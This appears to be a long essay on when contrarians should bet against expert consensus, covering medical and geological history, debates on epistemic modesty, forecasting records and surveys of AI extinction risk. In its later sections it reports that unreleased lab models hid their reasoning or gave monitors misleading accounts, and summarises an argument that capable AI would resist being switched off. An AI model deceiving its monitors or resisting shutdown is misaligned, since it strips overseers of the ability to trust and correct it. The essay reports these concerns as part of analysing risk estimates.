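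The stars probably did not block outsiders directly. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that review grant applications, and only three edited journals. The increase occurred mainly in areas that had lost an especially prominent scientist, which suggests that newcomers had been reluctant to challenge a famous name. So agreement in a small field with a dominant figure may be partly due to people staying away, which is a reason to give it less weight.

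Azoulay and colleagues found that newcomers mostly added new ideas alongside the old ones and did not radically disrupt the areas they entered. This finding isn't a reason to believe the opposite of the consensus. They also note that earlier studies found little evidence that established scientists are slower than novices to accept revolutionary theories.

### Pursuing a theory without believing it

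A scientist can have good reason to work on a theory that is probably false. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a field often does better if its members spread out across rival theories, even when they all agree on which one is most likely to be true.

Suppose that 100 scientists can work on theory A or theory B, and that exactly one of them is true. Everyone gives A an 80% chance. Each scientist who works on the true theory has a 5% chance of proving it. If all 100 work on A, the field has about an 80% chance of finding the answer, because it cannot find it if B is true. If 36 of them switch to B, the chance becomes

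0.8 × (1 − 0.95⁶⁴) + 0.2 × (1 − 0.95³⁶) ≈ 94%

which is about as high as it can go. The 36 can all go on thinking that B is probably false. An outsider who counted researchers would find 36% of them working on a theory to which everyone gives a 20% chance.

Kitcher also argued that selfish motives can help to spread scientists out. If these 100 cared only about credit, and everyone working on the winning theory got an equal share, about seven would move to B, where they would have fewer people to share with. The field's chance of success would then rise from 80% to 85%. Michael Strevens, another philosopher, argued in 2003 that the custom of giving all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first also helps to spread researchers usefully among projects. In the example of the 100 scientists, though, the field would do best with 36 people on B, far more than credit attracts. A field may therefore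 need more people working on unlikely ideas than its rewards attract.

Philosophers often use ulcers as an example. According to *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, researchers abandoned the bacterial theory in the mid-twentieth century and worked on the worse of the two theories for three decades. More research on bacteria might not have led to the discovery much sooner because, as Atwood notes, doctors had no simple and safe way to take stomach samples from living patients until flexible endoscopes spread in the late 1970s.

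The trial that Lykoudis asked for in 1967 didn't need an endoscope, because doctors could already see ulcers on X-rays. It would have taken 100 patients, and ulcers affect up to one person in ten. Someone who gave his theory only a 5% chance could sensibly have paid for the trial while betting that the pill would fail.

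## Can one tell in advance which consensus is wrong?

In 1980 most doctors were wrong about ulcers. To bet successfully against them, a contrarian would have had to pick out ulcers at the time from all the subjects on which doctors agreed and were right. Whether anyone can do this reliably is central to a dispute about "epistemic modesty". Epistemic modesty means forming beliefs mainly from what other people think, especially experts, rather than from one's own judgement of the arguments.

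### The case for deferring

Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) starts with two people who are equally good at identifying trees. After discussing all the evidence, Adam is 80% sure that a tree is an oak, and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees has no reason to favour either, so he should say 60%. Over thousands of such trees, he would make smaller errors that way than by always siding with one of them.

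Lewis argues that Adam should also say 60%. Adam knows that Beatrice is as reliable as he is, and an opinion isn't more likely to be right just because it is his. If he moves back towards 80% because he finds the leaves convincing, he counts them twice, since they were already his reason for saying 80%.

His next premise is that averaging cancels errors. If 100 people guess a number and their errors are independent, the average guess is typically ten times closer to the truth than one person's. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, the economists DellaVigna and Pope asked academics to forecast the results of 15 experimental treatments, and the average forecast beat nearly every individual one. Averaging just five forecasts gave much of the improvement. Full professors were no more accurate than assistant professors, and if anything less.

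Specialists know far more than outsiders. Lewis compares an outsider's brain to a sundial and the specialists' to an atomic clock. Someone who has read the clock learns almost nothing more from the sundial. He concludes that people should believe what an idealised consensus of experts would say, meaning one corrected for known biases and for experts who copied one another. In his view, they should give their own opinion no more weight than that of one other equally well-informed person.

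Simple averaging can fail when people hold different pieces of evidence. Lewis gives an example from the programmer Hal Finney. Two people each see a different one of two tossed coins, and each reports a 50% chance that both are heads. The average is 50%, but they can now be certain that both coins are heads, because anyone who had seen tails would have said 0%.

It can also be hard to say who the experts are. In the early 1940s, specialists in explosives would probably have denied that a bomb could be vastly more powerful than existing ones, while physicists on the Manhattan Project knew that it could. In a 2018 debate about modesty with Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, Lewis admitted that people can choose their experts to get the answer they want. Habryka added that if everyone forms opinions by watching everyone else, errors spread as they do in a market panic. Lewis's remedy is for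 people to keep two numbers. Adam can tell others that he would say 80% from the evidence alone, which helps them to average, while he himself believes 60%.

### Yudkowsky's reply

*Inadequacy and Modesty*, the first chapter of Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017), argues that incentives determine how far outsiders should trust a consensus. Yudkowsky trusts short-term share prices almost completely and wouldn't try to predict a 5% move in Microsoft's shares. Thousands of well-equipped traders look for pricing errors, and anyone who finds one makes money by correcting it.

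Yudkowsky's contrasting case is the Bank of Japan. Only the bank controls Japan's money supply, and its governors earn no bonus if the economy grows. If they make a mistake, nobody else can correct it or get rich by trying. An outsider therefore has no reason to assume that their policy is right, and may reasonably believe a critic with a good argument. Yudkowsky thought the bank was creating too little money, but he says he couldn't have profited from knowing this, because investors already expected Japanese companies to do badly.

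He also claims less for outsiders than his critics sometimes suggest. In a later chapter he says that picking the right side in an existing dispute among experts takes far less work than making an original contribution. Several Nobel laureates had criticised the Bank of Japan, so he was siding with some economists against others.

To show that he was right, Yudkowsky says that Japan's economy had been shrinking until the Bank of Japan changed course in 2013, and that it then grew by 2.3%. Matthew Barnett checked the official figures in *Noting an error in Inadequate Equilibria* (2023). Apart from the fall in the global financial crisis, the economy had not been shrinking before 2013. It grew about 2.0% that year, with no visible change in trend, and inflation stayed below the bank's 2% target for years. Barnett doesn't think that creating more money was a mistake. But the case, one of Yudkowsky's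 two main examples, no longer shows that an outsider can beat the experts.

In *Review of "Inadequate Equilibria," by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson praised the book but doubted that incentives explain most failures. He says that about two thirds of the problems in his own fights with bureaucracies each came down to one person who could have fixed the problem without losing anything and chose not to. If that is common, an outsider can't predict many failures by studying incentives.

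### How many cases, and how good an eye?

Yudkowsky's approach works only if many consensus positions are wrong and outsiders can tell which ones. Suppose 10 of 100 positions are wrong, and a perceptive contrarian attacks 60% of the wrong ones and 10% of the right ones. She attacks 6 wrong positions and 9 right ones, so 40% of her attacks are correct. If 50 of the 100 were wrong, she would attack 30 wrong positions and 5 right ones, and 86% of her attacks would be correct.

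Lewis's impression is that the best real contrarians beat chance but are still wrong more often than not. He compares them to venture capitalists, who expect most of their investments to fail. He concludes that an attack by a good contrarian should make one less confident in a consensus, but not lead one to believe the opposite. A contrarian who is right 40% of the time can still profit if the odds are long enough.

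Lewis asks critics who dismiss a field as biased, "How are you better?" Economists may have a poor forecasting record, but that helps critics only if their own is better. Ideology may distort economists' views, but it distorts amateurs' views too. Drug companies want to sell drugs, but a drug that works is easier to sell, so their research still leans towards the truth. Yudkowsky also warns sloppy readers in *Living in an Inadequate World*, the fourth chapter of his book, "You will detect inadequacy every time you go looking for it."

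The two sides disagree less than the argument suggests. *Against Modesty’s Bailey*, a post by one of Lewis's opponents, accepts that other people's opinions are evidence but rejects the stronger rule that nobody may favour their own view over the experts' without citing information the experts lack.

### Setting one field against another

Robin Hanson claims to have found a way to be contrarian and usually right. He learns the main results of many fields and looks for pairs of results that contradict each other. Since a field's consensus is usually correct, he only has to decide which of the two is more likely to be wrong. Experts in the field he decides against seldom accept the other field's authority, so anyone who sides against them still counts as a contrarian.

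Looking for contradictions between fields has a sound basis in probability. Suppose one field's claim has a 95% chance of being right and another's has an independent 80% chance. If someone then shows that the claims can't both be true, the first claim's chance falls to 79% and the second's to 17%. The second claim becomes a good one to bet against, even if both fields are reliable.

If both claims had started at 90%, though, each would fall to 47%, and the contradiction alone wouldn't show which was wrong. Hanson says choosing often isn't hard, but the age of the Earth was a difficult case. In 1897 the physicist Lord Kelvin calculated from the planet's cooling that it was 20 to 40 million years old. Many geologists argued for about 100 million, based on how slowly sediment builds up. Kelvin's method looked more rigorous, but the geologists were closer to the true figure of about 4.5 billion.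 An outsider also has to be sure the contradiction is real. Hanson notes that experts often know only the newspaper version of other fields, and an outsider may know only the newspaper version of both.

In another post, *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson argues that the best situation for a contrarian is a "conformity trap", in which people go along with something because everyone else does. For example, academics may use too much mathematics because their colleagues won't respect them otherwise. Many of them may privately agree with the contrarian, whose advantage lies in judging when others are ready to stop conforming.

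### A minority among specialists

The philosopher Bryan Frances argues in *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?* (2020) that specialists who disagree with their own field usually have no better excuse than outsiders. He considers a philosopher who learns that, among hundreds of specialists on a question, those who reject her view outnumber those who share it by at least four to one. A 2009 survey found roughly this split on free will. About 59% of philosophers thought free will compatible with determinism, 14% thought that we have free will and determinism is false, and 12% thought that we have no free will.

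She could ignore the survey, but it is strong evidence that the arguments go against her. She could reply that her view is more certain than any argument against it. Most people would say the same about arithmetic if shown a clever proof that the positive whole numbers add up to −1/12, but few minority views in philosophy are nearly as certain as arithmetic.

A dissenter could also explain away the majority. She may believe that she has decisive evidence, that the very best specialists agree with her, that her opponents don't really disagree, that bias has distorted the field's judgment, or that she judges this question better than they do. Frances thinks each of these is sometimes true, but rarely. To test the bias explanation, he imagines ten ordinary philosophers who hold 30 minority views between them. If bias explains the opposition to half of those views, the field misjudges evidence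 all the time, and it is hard to see how ten of its ordinary members judged it well.

Klier, in *Reason Trumps All*, replies that "usually" irrational allows exceptions, and that a shared bias can produce a majority. He cites a study in which extraversion, rather than expertise, was the main predictor of whether people thought free will compatible with determinism. But such a bias would justify only discounting the majority, and a philosopher can't infer from the existence of exceptions that she is one.

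A better reply is that a field's error may be confined to one question. The biologists who counted 48 human chromosomes were competent, and Tjio and Levan needed only a better technique to correct them. Frances's argument about the ten philosophers doesn't apply to such a case. He accepts that a specialist may reasonably hold out if she has key evidence the others lack, though he asks how she knows that they don't have key evidence she lacks. The remaining disagreement is about how common such cases are, and nobody has counted them.

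### Past hits, confidence and fame

Economists who correctly predicted extreme outcomes more often had worse records overall, Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang found in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), which used the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists. Yet many people choose whom to believe by looking for someone who once got a big call right when everyone else was wrong. The study covered forecasts by about 50 economists from July 2002 to July 2005 and counted a forecast as extreme if it was at least 20% above or below the average, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). The economist with the most correct extreme forecasts, six, missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others, Denrell reports in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (2013).

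People who make many wild predictions will get some right. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* quotes Fang's explanation that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme calls. Suppose 10 of 100 quarters have an extreme outcome. A reckless forecaster predicts extreme outcomes in 50 quarters chosen at random, so he gets about 5 of the 10 and raises 45 false alarms. A careful forecaster predicts 4 and gets 3 right. The reckless forecaster has more famous successes, but he is wrong in 50 quarters and the careful one in 8.

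In the last period Denrell and Fang studied, Sung Won Sohn was the most accurate forecaster, having correctly predicted high inflation. He credited a visit to a jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for $250 jeans. In the previous two periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Three years is a short record, and the 41.5% describes a single person, but Denrell and Fang found the same pattern in two laboratory experiments. The share of a bold forecaster's extreme predictions that came true is a better guide than the number that did.

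The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 probability estimates from 284 political and economic experts over 20 years (*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts*, 2019). Experience, speciality and even access to secret information made no difference to their accuracy. Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015) puts the average expert only slightly ahead of random guessing, and Tetlock found that the more famous experts were less accurate. In Smithsonian Magazine's *Why Experts are Almost Always Wrong*, he says the better forecasters knew "many small things", distrusted grand schemes and were modest about their skill.

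The experts were also overconfident. About 15% of the events they called impossible or nearly impossible happened, and more than a quarter of those they called certain did not. Even so, the opposite predictions would have been wrong far more often.

Confident, famous experts therefore deserve less weight, but that doesn't help much to identify a mistaken consensus, because most members of a consensus aren't famous, and the best-known contrarians often are. Tetlock's later forecasting tournament did find some people who were reliably good at forecasting. These "superforecasters" were ordinary volunteers, whom Tetlock identified by scoring their predictions. Lewis accepts that one should follow such people over intelligence analysts if their record is better, but adds that a typical member of his audience isn't a superforecaster.

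A persuasive contrarian argument is also weak evidence that the consensus is wrong. *Losing Faith In Contrarianism* describes taking seriously the claims that medicine doesn't improve health and that sleep is overrated, until detailed replies convinced its writer that neither case held up. Readers share surprising claims but don't read the dull reviews that answer them. This is one person's experience, and commenters objected that he had misread some of the contrarians.

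### Four tests to apply beforehand

A better sign is a long, scored record of the experts' past judgements in which most missed in the same direction. The error should also have continued after the period in which researchers first noticed it.

The claim that a consensus is wrong is more plausible when feedback is too weak to correct the error, because that explains why the error has lasted. C. Thi Nguyen's *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* describes subjects in which only an expert can tell who is an expert, because there is no test that an outsider can check. Experts in such a subject can be wrong for a long time, but so can their critics, who get no better feedback. Weak feedback alone is therefore a reason to trust everyone less, including oneself.

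The most direct sign that a consensus is wrong is new evidence that the experts have not answered. Lewis advises showing it to them. If it is as strong as the contrarian thinks, at least some should change their minds. He describes a bet that could settle this, in which a contrarian and a sceptic hire an expert to read the contrarian's case. The sceptic pays the fee if the expert moves substantially towards the contrarian's view, and the contrarian pays otherwise. Silence from experts is harder to interpret, since they may have ignored the evidence because it is weak.

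The last requirement is a price at which a bet against the consensus is worth making. Where there is no market, the bettor has to consider, instead of a price, the money, time or health they would lose by being wrong.

Analysts' growth forecasts and geologists' rejection of continental drift give different results on these tests.

| Test | Analysts' growth forecasts for favoured companies, after 1996 | Rejection of continental drift, about 1930 |
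|---|---|---|
| Measured error in a known direction | Yes: forecasts were far too high | No: nobody had scored geologists' judgements |
| Feedback too weak to correct it | Partly: each forecast takes years to check | Yes: no instrument could detect such slow movement |
| New evidence not yet answered | No: researchers had published the error | Partly: critics had no good account of the glacial traces |
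| A price at which to bet | Yes: share prices | No |

The analysts' forecasts pass the first test, which is enough to justify discounting them heavily. It isn't enough to make a bet profitable, because investors could read the research too, and the share price may already reflect the correction. The bet earned almost nothing extra once researchers had allowed for other known patterns.

Continental drift passed only the second test outright. Passing it explained how geologists could be wrong for decades, but didn't show that they were. By about 1960, the magnetism of old rocks had provided evidence for drift that geologists had not explained away, and the third test alone was then enough to justify independent dissent.

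Nobody offered bets on continental drift, so the closest thing to a bet was doing the research, as with the trial Lykoudis asked for.

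## Is there an expert consensus on AI risk to bet against?

All four tests assume that the experts share a view. Scott Alexander once thought he was defying an expert consensus on AI. He and his friends worried that machines more intelligent than people might escape human control and kill everyone, and self-appointed defenders of science called them crackpots. When he looked into it, he found that many prominent researchers shared the worry, and at a conference at Asilomar in California he heard people from MIT and Harvard describe it. In the 2017 essay where he also checked the list of ridiculed geniuses, he concluded that nobody could claim a consensus in favour of the theories of Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who had done most to popularise the worry, but that it was also "indefensible" to claim a consensus against them.

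### The 2023 survey of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. In autumn 2023 it and its collaborators wrote to about 20,000 people who had recently published in six leading AI conferences and journals. About 15% replied, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778. Each respondent got one of three questions, chosen at random, about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

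| Cause and time limit in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Width of the middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances, no time limit | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 19 points |
| Human inability to control advanced AI, no time limit | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 29 points |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 19.9 points |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high numbers. For example, five people who answer 0%, 1%, 5%, 15% and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The researchers' consensus is therefore a risk of one in twenty by the median or about one in six by the mean.

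The second row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could destroy humanity, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together, yet its median is twice as high. Different people answered the two questions, and perhaps mentioning control made the danger easier to picture.

How a survey asks about extinction risk can greatly change the answers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes an earlier study by the same institute. College graduates put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5% when they answered in percentages. When they answered as "1 in X", after seeing examples such as the odds of dying by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million.

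In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Katja Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' 5%. She argues that someone who meant one in a million would type 0% or 1%, and that researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than everyone else's.

Critics also suspected that worried researchers were more likely to reply. Grace points out that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95% of those who answered any question reached the end of the survey. Among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, the median was still 5%. So the 5% probably isn't the result of worried researchers replying more often, although nobody knows what the 85% who never replied think.

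Headlines in January 2024 reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised this interpretation of the survey. The question also covered permanent disempowerment, and Grace accepts that the answers don't show how much of the 5% is extinction. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025.

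### Newer panels

The Forecasting Research Institute now surveys a standing panel of 339 experts from industry, universities and policy work, described in Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues' *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the people alive within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median answers for two scenarios, one in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030 and another in which it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

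| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

People who accept all these figures can still disagree about the overall risk. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and assumes progress will otherwise be slow, gets a risk of 0.25 × 10% + 0.75 × 2% = 4% by 2100. Someone who gives rapid progress a 75% chance gets 8%.

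The Forecasting Research Institute asked panellists what share of the panel would, in 2030, pick each scenario as the closest match to reality. *Introducing LEAP* first reported the answers as if they were the scenarios' probabilities, and the institute corrected it after critics objected. The average panellist expected 23% of the panel to choose rapid progress. That is a forecast of the panel's opinion, so it can't go straight into the sum above.

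Other surveys sound more alarming partly because they count smaller disasters as catastrophes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025, over three rounds in which they could see one another's answers. On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The highest figure, 21.5%, was for AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or designing weapons. But a catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, whereas a tenth of the world's population is about 800 million people.

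At a still lower threshold for catastrophe, the institute's panel gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Members of the public gave a 35% chance.

The closest thing to an official consensus is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated a member of the report's advisory panel. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the report describes expert opinion as varying widely on whether AI systems might come to operate outside anyone's control.

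### Who ends up in each group

People who work on preventing catastrophe give much higher estimates of AI risk than AI researchers in general. In February 2026, the organisers of a gathering for leaders in AI safety and related fields polled attendees, and 59 agreed to share their answers. Their median chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%. These high estimates may partly reflect selection, since few people spend their careers trying to prevent a disaster they don't expect. But these specialists may also know the arguments better than anyone, and a poll can't separate the two effects.

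Interest in the subject may be enough to shift a group's average estimate of AI risk. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the topic gave an average of 50.5% before it began. Researchers averaged 16.2% on the same question in the 2023 survey, though AI also advanced a good deal between the survey and the event.

Superforecasters are at the other end. They have good records on events a few months or years away, but nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions. In a 2022 tournament covering every kind of global disaster, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance of human extinction by 2100 and the median domain expert gave 6%, according to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found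 that the two groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's short-term questions.

Superforecasters aren't always less worried than the experts, however. In 2026 they gave the event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage a 70% chance, while the experts gave it 62%. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

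Staff at AI companies are an unusual sample because people who think AI will never amount to much seldom join, and people who are sure it will kill everyone seldom stay. Many of the rest are worried. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has put the chance of a civilisation-scale disaster at 10–25%. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked the US government to support tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They saw a "real risk" of AI accelerating beyond human control but gave no probability, so someone who puts that risk at 2% and someone who puts it at 50% could both have signed.

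In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, accused both companies of racing towards self-improving AI at the risk of human extinction (Klainerman, 2026, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*). A senior Anthropic researcher then put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10% (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning AI with human wishes, saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (quoted in Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

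### The models that stay inside

In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, published by the news site Axios in November, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believe their strongest models can be released safely. More than two dozen sources told her that the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain in internal tests. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the people monitoring them.

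The employees disagree about what to do. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models. They are also debating whether to keep the best models for internal use only. OpenAI told Mills it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it may hold back even at a cost.

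These employees have seen systems that university researchers and superforecasters haven't, so their doubts deserve more weight than another opinion poll. But two dozen sources are a small part of the two companies' staff, and employees who are more alarmed have more reason to talk to a reporter. Their complaint is also narrower than a forecast of catastrophe, since a model that helps criminals break into banks would be unsafe to release even if it didn't threaten humanity's survival.

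### Dissenters on both sides

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists prominent people's estimates of the chance of an AI disaster. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives more than 95%, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, gives less than 0.01%.

Yudkowsky set out his case with Nate Soares in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that because developers train an AI system by rewarding behaviour that scores well, rather than writing its goals into it, the system may end up pursuing something that merely went along with high scores. Evolution similarly left people with a taste for sugar that now makes them ill. A system much more capable than people would have reasons to gather resources and resist being switched off, whatever its goals were. Engineers usually learn from failures, but the first serious failure of such a system might kill everyone.

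People who accept each step can still doubt the 95%. Suppose the disaster requires five things to happen, such as somebody building the system and its goals turning out wrong. If each has a 90% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is 59%, and reaching 95% requires about 99% for each. Soares has replied that this is backwards, because survival requires several things to go right. Much of the disagreement is over which description is right, and survey averages can't settle that.

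LeCun thinks that humans' wish to dominate comes from their evolution as a social species, not from intelligence, and that engineers can build AI with fixed objectives and guardrails. He also expects systems trained mainly on text to fall well short of human understanding. In 2024 he argued that before worrying about controlling machines smarter than us, researchers needed some hint of a design for one smarter than a house cat. That comparison is much less convincing now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, though a proof doesn't test a machine's grasp of the physical world. His claim about motives doesn't depend on the comparison.

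Klainerman, a mathematician at Princeton, defends a newer version of the sceptical case. AI systems already improve parts of the machinery they learn with, but he argues that they do so under human direction and towards human-supplied objectives. He compares this with biologists' attempts to create life from simple chemicals, which in seventy years have produced many of the components but no system that keeps itself going. He also doesn't see what score a machine could have maximised to discover calculus.

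AI researchers are split on this question. Grace and colleagues asked whether AI that does nearly all research could speed up technological progress more than tenfold within five years. The median respondent gave the argument about an even chance of being broadly correct, as in 2016 and 2022. Klainerman's argument also covers only one route to disaster. Humans could keep directing the improvements and still end up with a system they can't control, and Mills's sources fear something like this.

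### Which opposite?

A contrarian can't simply believe the opposite of what experts think about AI, because their median estimate of a 5% chance that it destroys humanity has no single opposite. If she takes the estimate to mean that AI probably won't destroy humanity, the opposite is a 95% chance of disaster, and she agrees with Yudkowsky. But she could also take it to mean that the danger is real, in which case the opposite is that the danger is negligible, and she agrees with LeCun.

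The two sides make this worse by disagreeing about what most experts think. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by researchers at the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, describes a "broad consensus in the field" that catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is a significant threat. In October 2023, LeCun wrote that very few of his academic colleagues believed in doomsday scenarios. A reader who wants to bet against the majority will reject or accept the danger depending on which of these claims they read.

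In the survey from that same autumn, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, which doesn't fit LeCun's picture well. But 68% thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and the median estimate of the chance of disaster was low, so the researchers as a group didn't share Yudkowsky's view either.

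Discounting the researchers' 5% estimate gives a definite answer only for someone with a prior, and that prior determines whether the answer is above or below 5%. Suppose two people each give their own view a weight of one quarter and the researchers' estimate three quarters. If one would have said 40% unaided, she arrives at about 14%. If the other would have said 0.1%, he arrives at about 4%.

### Where experts do agree

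Agreement is much stronger on some related questions. In 2023, 70% of the researchers wanted society to prioritize AI safety research more, and 82% thought it likely that some AI systems in 2043 would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. Fifty-four percent called the problem of making AI do what people want, rather than what they literally ask for, very important or among the most important in the field. In the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists methods for assessing the risk of losing control among the priorities its contributors agreed on.

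There is an expert consensus on these questions, and someone betting against it would have to argue that AI safety needs less research or that faster progress is safer. But experts disagree about how likely a disaster is, how soon AI could cause one, and whether governments would respond to early accidents in time to prevent it.

Since Alexander's essay, researchers' forecasts have changed much more on timing than on risk. The median researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance in both 2016 and 2023. In the 2016 survey, researchers gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2061. In the 2023 survey that date was 2047, and nearly all the change came after 2022.

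Views on policy seem to have moved as well. In 2023, 35% of the researchers said slower AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress, and the rest chose the current speed. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys had different questions and respondents, so the size of the change is uncertain, but the direction matches what company staff said in the same year.

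## What has betting against expert opinion on AI earned?

Forecasts of AI catastrophe can't be checked yet, but forecasts of AI progress can be checked every few months. Most bets that progress would be slower than experts predicted would have lost. Bets against AI shares did better in late 2026, but only for people who started on the right date.

### Forecasts and outcomes

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own for the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies tended to overestimate it, and Todd thinks that anyone who read their "six months" as "six to 18 months" would have done well.

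| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
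| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts in the first two rows were already higher than most people's.

The largest miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few who predicted it. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent AI sceptic, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

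Cautious forecasters were right on other questions. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. Todd's own median forecast for the leading AI companies' revenue at the end of 2026, $225 billion, may prove too high. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, suggested in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon outperform them. *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has admitted his mistake about jobs.

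Todd's timing also makes the errors look more one-sided than they are. In October 2026 he could already show that a forecast for December was too low if AI had passed it, but he couldn't show that one was too high until December. But this can't explain a gap as wide as 32% against 94%.

The 2022 tournament on global disasters has less of this problem, because the Forecasting Research Institute chose the questions in advance. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions with known answers, including results on four AI benchmarks. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

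| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition maths) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Each outcome was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. The four ratios multiply to about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better if the outcomes were independent. But all four followed from language models improving faster than expected, so the true ratio is probably much closer to 4 than to 65.

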